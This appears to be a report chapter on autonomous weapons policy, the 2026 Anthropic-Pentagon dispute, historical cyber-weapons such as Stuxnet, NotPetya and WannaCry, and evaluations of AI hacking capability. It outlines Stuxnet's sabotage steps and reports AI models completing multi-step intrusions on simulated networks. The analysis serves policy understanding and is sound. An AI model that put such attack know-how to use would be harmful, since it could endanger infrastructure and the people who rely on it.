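A drone 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a jammer beside the target receives 100 times as much jamming as signal. Pilots can change frequencies or use a cable. Another solution is a drone that no longer needs the link to its pilot once it is close to the target.

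Ukraine used such drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the signal, pick out and prioritise targets with onboard cameras and software, and explode on impact. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 500 metres from the target, nobody can call it back during the last 20 seconds, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

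The older Predator and Reaper drones had instructions to fly home or circle when they lost contact. A drone that instead finishes its attack after losing contact has a considerable military advantage, because the enemy's jammers are less useful against it. This change also removes a safeguard, although the pilot's choice of target still limits what the drone does.

Russia's V2U, a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it, may go further. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper they warn that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Much of what the public knows about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has examined captured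 equipment but serves one side in the war. Even with the wreckage, it would be hard to prove how much a drone did without an operator on a particular flight.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. As with the acoustic torpedoes, whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the targets. An operator can select a single target or a specific group. The directive also defines an **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system**, which selects and engages targets by itself but is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

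Under these definitions, a Phalanx in automatic mode is operator-supervised. A drone diving at a tank the pilot picked is still semi-autonomous if it loses its link. The directive counts, for example, a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class such as one model of tank.

Just Security points out a difficulty with this. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original group, it is unclear whether a person selected the targets. The delay could turn a semi-autonomous attack into an autonomous one without any change to the drones.

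The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The directive does not require a permanent link to an operator, so a jammed drone might lawfully continue an attack alone if it could stay within those limits. Otherwise it would have to give up the attack, because jamming would prevent it from getting more input.

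Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Where a weapon uses AI, the Pentagon must be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. But the directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not as getting the risk as low as possible by never firing.

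The directive requires some autonomous weapons to pass a senior review twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces can use them. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Lawfare calls the belief that it does a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Pentagon.

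The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that tests are realistic and that lawyers have examined the weapon. The first requirement is deliberately flexible. Just Security notes that American diplomats defended its vague wording in 2016, arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by firing at objects rather than people. This second exemption would cover most uses of the Phalanx and Patriot against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply at all to mines or to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace.

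Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. Lawfare cites a congressional report that identified no weapon that had gone through one by 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner 2026) covers an October report by Congress's auditors, in which officials said that weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's wider AI guidelines.

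### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a dispute began over a company's control of the AI it sells. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Secretary Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use".

In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two exceptions. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but said today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

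Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, because elected leaders and commanders, unlike a company, answer for those decisions.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. A judge temporarily blocked the designation, according to Hoodline's *Trump Fast-Tracks Military AI, Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026). Anthropic told the court that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the military's own systems.

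Even if the Pentagon had no plans for the forbidden uses, it may have had reason to resist the exceptions. Just Security points out that people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A contract that banned fully autonomous weapons could have led to arguments over missile defence, where a system like the Patriot may have to fire without waiting for human approval. Anthropic's concern about reliability was also reasonable, and the Pentagon's own directive requires realistic testing for the same reason. The two sides disagreed more about who should decide than about whether the models were ready.

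### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump's answer was that the government should decide. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

The memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies can do this through contracts or other means. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced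 AI' into military hands* connects the rule directly to the dispute with Anthropic.

The rule has a good military justification. If a company can switch off a system from its headquarters, an enemy who breaks into the company's computers might be able to do the same. A soldier relying on the system could also lose it during a fight because of a billing error or a change of chief executive. Bondar and Mande make a similar argument for government ownership of the software that coordinates drones.

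But a company may be the first to discover that its model has a dangerous fault. Under the rule, it can still warn the government and offer a correction, but it cannot withdraw the model on its own authority. It is also unclear how the rule applies to a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests, since the model could stop in the middle of a task without anyone at the company acting.

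The memorandum defines "controllability" as being able to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". Shutting the system down would be one such action, but the definition does not require an off switch or specify who must be able to act or how quickly. A Phalanx that an officer can stop within a second would meet the definition, and so might a targeting program whose errors analysts correct the following week.

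The government therefore keeps control over both the machine and its supplier. A week after the memorandum, it also used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, and a Defense News article on 16 September still cited the 2023 version. It is still unclear what the update will change, or whether officials have already made changes in private.

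Critics have mostly had to respond to the order itself. In a letter from his office (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how a rushed update would prevent weapons from hitting American troops or civilians in allied countries. He also raised the risk that an adversary could trick a hastily tested weapon into causing such an incident, so that the host country would expel American forces. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

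### Maven and the school in Minab

AI can reduce human control even when it doesn't fire weapons itself. Maven, a system built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026, and Bondar and Mande describe it as software that people already use, unlike some of the Pentagon's more ambitious plans.

The United States used Maven in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This average suggests how many decisions people had to check, but not how long anyone spent on each, because many people worked at once and planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand.

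One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

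The competing explanations may be compatible. If an old record listed the school as a military building, Maven could have processed the record correctly and an officer could have approved the result in good faith. The fault would then lie in the data and in the lack of time or effort to check it. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed.

The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in soon enough. She said that person often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge it. The Patriot crew in 2003 had the same difficulty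 with a much simpler computer.

### Faster autonomy or human judgment

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly, and to win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

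A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The officials' memo notes that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

Bondar and Mande argue for moving faster. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike needs three to six people to get one small drone to its target, so an army that wants to use thousands of drones will run out of operators. Keeping people out of danger also matters. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande add that Russia learns from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They want the United States to experiment in its own exercises before using the weapons in war.

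Ray Ramos, a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, argues that people should stay in charge of lethal decisions. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI could have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but could not have made the decision for him. He argues that computers match patterns without understanding what people intend, and gives the example of a child crouching by a city street, who might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

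His own story does not support this well, because a trained person with good information still made the wrong decision. A machine could improve on that without being perfect. His argument about responsibility is stronger. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and nobody can expect a drone to do the same.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean and the sky, but the Patriot shootings suggest that the sky is not always uncluttered. The risk in 2003 depended on how many friendly aircraft were flying, and the computer's mistakes were most dangerous when there were few enemy missiles to find among those aircraft.

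War may also lead armed forces to accept less dependable AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, reason that time pressure and scarce resources could favour quick deployment over safety. They call this idea speculative and note that commanders also have a reason to resist unsafe systems, because they generally want weapons that behave predictably.

The need for speed is most convincing when the enemy controls how much time there is to respond. A crew has little time to stop an incoming missile, and the attack on the Stark shows what can happen when a ship's gun is not ready to fire. Jamming is a reasonable argument for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has recently checked. Neither argument applies to a fixed building that planners can examine before an attack. A faster targeting system may let an army hit more such buildings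 in a day, but the army has chosen that pace and can slow down to check who is inside.

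## Cyber-weapons: what they are, what they have done and how they are stopped

A **cyber-weapon** is software made to damage, disrupt or take control of an opponent's computers, even if nobody has used it. It can also harm what those computers run, such as a power station or a bank's payment system. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out cyberspace, although a cyber-weapon can run for months without an operator on computers its makers have never seen.

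Other definitions cover different tools. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyberwarfare, includes tools that can injure people or damage objects by design or intent, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber weapons* (2015). The National Security Archive quotes a definition by Thomas Rid, a scholar of war, that also includes code meant only to threaten harm. Lin's definition, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, is the broadest and includes programs that only copy secrets.

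### Espionage, crime and jamming

The same program can be used for espionage or for crime. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works the same way whether a gang or a government runs it. *Easier Said than Done* (2014), a legal article, gives the example of a bank whose money is disappearing. The customers want the theft to stop, and it makes little difference to them whether the thief is a criminal or a spy. "Cyberwarfare" is a narrower term. The Congressional Research Service (2015) found no clear official definition, but said that people usually use it to mean an action by one state against another that is equivalent to an armed attack.

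Jamming, by contrast, drowns out a radio link with noise without running anything on the opponent's computers, and the link works again when the noise stops. The nearest thing in software is a denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a website more requests than it can answer. In 2007 such an attack kept Estonians from using government, news and banking sites. The attack counts as a use of cyber-weapons because software disrupted the computers, even though the effect was temporary.

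A tool that can either steal or destroy is harder to classify. Suppose a spy agency has a program on a foreign ministry's computers that lets it copy any file. The same access would let it delete them. Lin points out that an attack differs from spying only in its payload, the part of the program that acts once it is inside, and that operators can sometimes replace the payload remotely. A ministry that finds the program usually cannot tell what it was for.

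Under this report's definition, the program is a cyber-weapon because it gives the agency control of the computers, even if nobody has deleted anything yet. A program that can only record passwords and send them to the agency is not a cyber-weapon. The definition covers many tools that agencies would call ordinary spying equipment. However, the alternatives are to wait for damage or guess what the agency intends, and both are risky for the ministry.

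### Access, spread and effect

Herr (2014), in *PrEP*, divides a cyber-weapon into a method of propagation, one or more exploits, and a payload. In practice these parts do three jobs:

- **Access.** The weapon gets into a computer, for example on a USB stick or in an email attachment, and often uses an exploit to gain control.
- **Spread.** Some weapons, called worms, copy themselves to other computers. Others stay where their operators put them.
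- **Effect.** The payload steals, alters or destroys something, either at once or much later.

*Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability* (Hall, 2017) stresses that an exploit works only while the flaw it uses exists. The most valuable exploits use a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has had no days to repair. Using the exploit may reveal the flaw, and the maker can then release a patch. This is why Lin says that attackers can often use a given cyber-weapon only once.

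Because owners take time to install patches, the exploit loses its value gradually. In a simplified model, each infected computer reaches *n* others before someone cleans it, and a share *u* of those are still unpatched. The number of new infections it causes is:

*n × u*

A worm keeps spreading as long as each infected computer infects more than one other on average. If each would infect 20 others with no patching, owners have to patch more than 95% of vulnerable computers before the worm starts to die out.

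### Stuxnet

Stuxnet sabotaged gas centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main plant for enriching uranium. These centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter form that reactors and bombs need. Lin notes that many people hold the United States, and possibly Israel, responsible for Stuxnet.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, compared the code with what was known about the plant and found two separate attacks. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that its engineers had fitted valves to shut off a broken one while the others kept running. An early version of Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers that worked these valves:

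1. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings.
2. It played the recording in a loop, so that the control room saw nothing unusual.
3. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out.
4. The rising pressure put extra stress on the rotors, the spinning tubes inside.
5. It ended the attack before the damage became bad enough to give it away.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says this version was apparently active by late 2007. It attacked six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one module of the plant.

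A simpler version followed in 2009 and changed the speed of the rotors. It raised their speed from about 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it sent commands to slow them almost to a stop and speed them up again, which took 50 minutes. A rotor shakes hard at certain speeds, like a washing machine on its way up to a full spin, and it can break each time it passes through those speeds.

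The higher speed was dangerous by itself. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube is roughly:

*stress = ρ × v²*

Here *ρ* is the density of the metal and *v* is the speed of the wall. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives the normal wall speed of an IR-1 as 334 metres a second and calculates that Stuxnet's top setting would raise it to 443. That is a third faster but raises the stress by about 76%, and the aluminium can withstand only about 440 to 450 metres a second. However, the rotors may not have reached the top setting in 15 minutes, and the slowdown may have ended before they lost much speed.

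Albright and colleagues used international inspectors' reports to estimate the losses. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Centrifuges of this type, the IR-1, could break at a rate of 10% a year without sabotage, or about 870 a year in a plant that size. But these losses seem to have come within a few months and mostly in one module. Faulty parts might also explain them, and the researchers could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that Stuxnet was written to attack. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

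The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even less certain. Production of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges broke, although it might have risen more without Stuxnet. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that the same researchers later called the attack's effect significant but accepted that Iran's stockpile kept growing. Langner estimated a delay of two years. He thinks the attackers wanted to wear out the centrifuges and make Iran's engineers doubt themselves, since Iran had thousands of spares and could have recovered from sudden destruction.

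Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the program in on a laptop or USB stick. The security company Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September 2010. About 60% were in Iran, and the rest were spread across more than 150 countries.

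Contractors who worked at Natanz probably carried Stuxnet to their other clients. Some of those clients linked distant offices over the internet, and the program spread abroad through those links. Langner rejects the popular account that a programming error let it escape onto the internet, because it copied itself only through USB sticks and trusted networks. It did little harm to most of the computers it infected, since its payload acted only on controllers set up like those at Natanz.

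By January 2011, software makers had patched every known flaw that Stuxnet used, according to ESET's *Stuxnet Information and Resources* (2011). The Windows exploits no longer worked on patched computers, but the rest of the code could still be useful. Langner explains that Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers through their normal features, which a manufacturer cannot quickly repair. Anyone who studied the code could learn how to feed a control room false readings.

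### NotPetya

NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, did far more damage with the help of EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that takes control of a Windows computer over a network. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue that April with other stolen tools. The security expert Matthew Hickey, whose comments Snopes (2017) reprinted, said that the leak "effectively puts cyber weapons in the hands of anyone who downloads it". Microsoft had already released a patch, but according to *WannaCry ransomware attack*, many organisations had not installed it, some because they ran their computers day and night and others because they feared it would break programs they relied on.

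NotPetya's makers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. On 27 June they sent the worm to the company's customers disguised as an update. It spread from there by using EternalBlue and by collecting passwords from each computer's memory to log in to others. One unpatched machine could therefore expose a company that had patched all the rest. The worm scrambled the computers' disks and displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had no means of unlocking the files, even for victims who paid.

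The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the worm. Most of the victims were in Ukraine, but many foreign companies with offices there lost their computers too, and the worm even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. A White House assessment put the worldwide total at more than $10 billion, a rough figure because it depends on how one counts lost business.

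### Shutting down software

Stuxnet had an expiry date that neutralised it, like the timer in a mine. It checked the date before infecting a Windows computer, and after 24 June 2012 it would exit without doing anything. It also deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers. These limits show that its makers had thought about how far it might spread, but it still caused 100,000 infections before the expiry date.

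The makers had much less control over copies that had already reached their target. Langner found nothing in the program that could remove the malicious code from an infected controller, so somebody at the plant would have had to reload the original code. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connections to the servers through which the attackers sent updates. After that the attackers could not reach the program inside Iran, and it kept running on its own.

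Flame, a large spying program that researchers found in Iran and announced in May 2012, could record sound through a computer's microphone and create hidden accounts that let its operators back in. This gave them enough control for Flame to meet the definition of a cyber-weapon. Shortly before or after the announcement, Flame's operators sent out a removal command, a file that deleted more than 160 other files and four folders, then overwrote the space with random characters to hide what had been there. The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012) reports that Symantec captured the command on computers it had deliberately left open to infection.

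Flame survived the removal command. Researchers had already taken over many of the web addresses that Flame contacted for instructions, so its operators could reach only some of the copies. The removal file also gave researchers a list of Flame's parts. Deleting copies from victims' computers did not affect the makers' source code, the text from which programmers make a program. *Flame 2.0* (Guerrero-Saade and Cutler, 2019) describes a new version built on the same source code in early 2014, almost two years after the removal command, and probably used until 2016.

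WannaCry, a ransomware worm that also used EternalBlue, began spreading on 12 May 2017, six weeks before NotPetya, and hit computers in nearly 100 countries, including those of British hospitals. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned, and shut down if it got an answer. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how the researcher Marcus Hutchins, known online as MalwareTech, registered the address that afternoon, hoping to track the worm. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year as part of his job. Registering this one halted the outbreak a little over seven hours after it began.

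The makers may have put the address there as an off switch in case the worm got out of control. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) suggests that it may instead have been a way to avoid study. Researchers often run malware on an isolated computer that answers every web request, so an answer from a nonexistent address would be a sign that someone was studying the worm. Either way, anyone could turn the worm off by buying the address.

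The kill switch was also easy to get around. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a nearly identical new sample that checked a different address. The company registered that address too, and about one infected computer a second began contacting it. A copy with the check removed would have had no switch, and a computer with no route to the internet cannot receive the reply that stops the worm. Sablak's *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead* (2025) notes that WannaCry stopped chip production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for several days in 2018, after a supplier brought in an infected tool.

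NotPetya had no remote kill switch. Researchers found that it would leave a computer alone if the computer already contained a file with a particular name, but someone had to create that file on each machine before the worm arrived.

The four conditions for stopping a machine (noticing in time, getting an order through, no resistance or copying, and an acceptable loss) also apply to software, but with different results. People often notice too late. Someone sent a sample of Stuxnet to a virus-scanning website in 2007, and nobody recognised it for years. An order may not get through, as in Iran after August 2010. Losing a copy is usually acceptable because the owners can make another for free, although they may also lose a valuable exploit.

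Cyber-weapons differ most from the runaway drones and missiles of the twentieth century in that they can copy themselves and resist removal. Stuxnet was designed to copy itself, hide its files and restore them if someone deleted them. It followed fixed rules and had nothing like a wish to survive, but it was still harder to remove than the Snark missile would have been if a fighter had caught up with it, because there was no single object to shoot down. Defenders can seize the addresses from which a worm gets its orders, disconnect a network or wipe a computer, but disconnecting and wiping also deprive the owner of the machines the defenders are trying to save.

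### How much cyber-weapons matter in war

In 2012 Rid argued that "cyber war" was a misleading name, because war is violent and no cyberattack had killed anyone. *Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) added that a more destructive weapon takes more money, time and intelligence to build, and probably works against fewer targets. The Register's *The cyber-weapons paradox* (2012) describes Rid's view that the deeper a program can get into one system, the less trouble it is likely to cause any other.

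Falliere and colleagues estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten main developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner thinks its makers also needed to test it on a working copy of the centrifuges it targeted, filled with real uranium gas. NotPetya caused enormous damage to thousands of unrelated targets without any such copy. But it won Russia no concession from Ukraine, which supports Rid and McBurney's point that destructive cyber-weapons may have little political use.

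The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyberattacks usually do temporary damage, which does not change the balance of power unless an army takes advantage of it before the victim recovers. He concluded that cyberattacks mostly help states that are already strong. Jon Lindsay reached a similar conclusion about Stuxnet the same year. He judged that it delayed Iran's programme modestly and that only a powerful state could have achieved this, which counts against the idea that cyber-weapons let the weak threaten the strong. Langner disagreed about later attacks, arguing that a group that did not need Stuxnet's precision could use its methods against easier targets, such as ordinary power or water systems, without a state's resources.

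The war in Ukraine gives Gartzke and Lindsay considerable support. About an hour before the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut the remote link to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. But *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Russia's cyberattacks in the opening phase were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly. Later attacks had little connection with the fighting on the ground. Russian hackers mostly went back to spying, which helped find targets for missiles and drones.

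That last use is easy to undervalue because another weapon may do the damage, as when stolen information helps a missile hit a power station. Cyber-weapons have also helped conventional forces more directly. Caracas briefly lost power in January 2026 as American forces entered Venezuela, and Bahrami and colleagues count this as a well-timed cyber operation. They also accept that special forces were decisive and that the United States was much stronger than its opponent.

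The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains these limits as a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which gaining one usually means losing some of the others. Stuxnet's makers had close control over the damage but spent years on the operation. NotPetya's makers got speed and intensity but too little control to keep the worm from spreading to an oil company in their own country.

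### Whether AI changes the verdict

Bahrami and colleagues accept most of this record up to now but blame it on human limits. People can find only so many flaws, watch so many targets and run so many operations at once. An AI system that kept finding new flaws could replace an exploit as soon as a defender patched it. It could also watch a target for changes that would break the attack. (The choice between using an exploit and saving it would then matter less, because the attacker would have others.)

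They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. In the simplest version, an attacker disables *a* systems a day and the defenders restore *r*. After *t* days, the number out of action is:

*(a − r) × t*

If the attacker disables 100 systems a day and the defenders restore 80, 600 will be out of action after 30 days, even though each one can be repaired. If the defenders can restore 100 a day, the backlog never grows. In 2022, Ukraine's defenders restored systems quickly enough to keep up.

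AI could raise both numbers. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that AI helps defenders find and repair flaws, but they expect attackers to benefit more for now. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything and can't use new tools until they have met purchasing and safety rules. The argument is more plausible for a hospital with old equipment than for a large software company that can search its own code for flaws first.

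Their best evidence is a series of attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. In October 2021 one disabled about 80% of Iran's 4,300 petrol stations. Another disabled about 70% in December 2023, even though Iran had two years to improve its defences. In June 2022 hackers used a steel mill's own cameras to check that the floor was clear, then caused a spill of molten steel and a fire. In June 2025, during Israel's air campaign, attackers reportedly erased data at an Iranian bank and destroyed $90 million held by a cryptocurrency exchange.

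These cases show that attackers can do physical damage, hit the same kind of target twice and choose when to strike. They are weaker evidence about the role of AI. The petrol station and steel mill attacks of 2021 and 2022 came before language models could do much hacking, so capable attackers evidently managed without them. Bahrami and colleagues argue that people could not monitor so many hidden ways into Iranian systems, and infer that AI helps to keep them open, but they do not document this. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, which develops AI for hacking, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

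The paper dates from March 2026, just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and found no complete public example of a strategic cyber campaign that depended on AI. AI-run intrusions have advanced since then. With better hacking, an attacker would still face Gartzke's problem of turning temporary damage into a lasting gain. Iran's petrol stations reopened after both attacks, and its government did not give way.

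## What AI systems can now do in cyber operations

Automated hacking is older than today's language models. In August 2016, seven computers competed in Las Vegas in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA organised to see whether machines could find and repair software flaws by themselves. The teams could not help their machines once play began.

Each machine defended its own copies of the same programs. DARPA had commissioned them for the contest, with flaws planted in them, and they ran on a stripped-down operating system built for the purpose. A machine had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and show that it could exploit its rivals' copies. Its score for each program was:

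*availability × security × evaluation*

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a repair broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals the machine had broken into. A machine that kept a program working perfectly, kept everyone out and broke into three of its six rivals scored 100 × 2 × 1.5, or 300. A repair that kept rivals out but halved the program's availability gained nothing, because 50 × 2 equals 100 × 1. The companies that put off installing the patch against WannaCry faced a similar trade-off between security and availability.

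Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then came last in a contest against some of the world's best human hacking teams.

### Planted flaws in real software

The seven teams in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, built systems that combined language models with older testing tools. The systems had to find flaws that DARPA had planted in real open-source programs and write repairs that left the programs working.

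DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws in August 2025, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43 of them. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. The average cost per task was about $152.

The totals combine the work of seven systems, so no single one did that well. A task could end without finding a flaw, so the cost per flaw was higher than $152. Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of review, but the systems also found 18 real flaws, which suggests that the skill carries over. The contest rewarded finding and repairing flaws, and did not test whether a system could break into a network and move around inside it.

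### How long a task a model can finish

AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. AI systems' success rate on apprentice-level tasks, which require one to three years' experience, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. If this length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of:

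*2^(t/d)*

At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Claude Mythos Preview reached eight hours about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. It succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out.

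AISI gives reasons for caution about the trend. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and the newest models complete nearly all the tasks, so the tests can no longer measure these models' limits. However, leaving out any single model gives a pre-Mythos doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on one result.

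AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a length. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from AISI's choice of tasks.

### Break-ins on simulated networks

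A real intrusion takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end it. AISI tests whether AI models can complete a whole intrusion using simulated networks called cyber ranges. The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

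Small gains in reliability make a large difference over so many steps. If a model completes each step with probability *s*, and one failure ends the run, it finishes all 32 with probability:

*s³²*

A model that gets each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs, and one that does so 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real models can retry a failed step, so this is only a rough picture, but it helps explain why scores on long tasks can jump.

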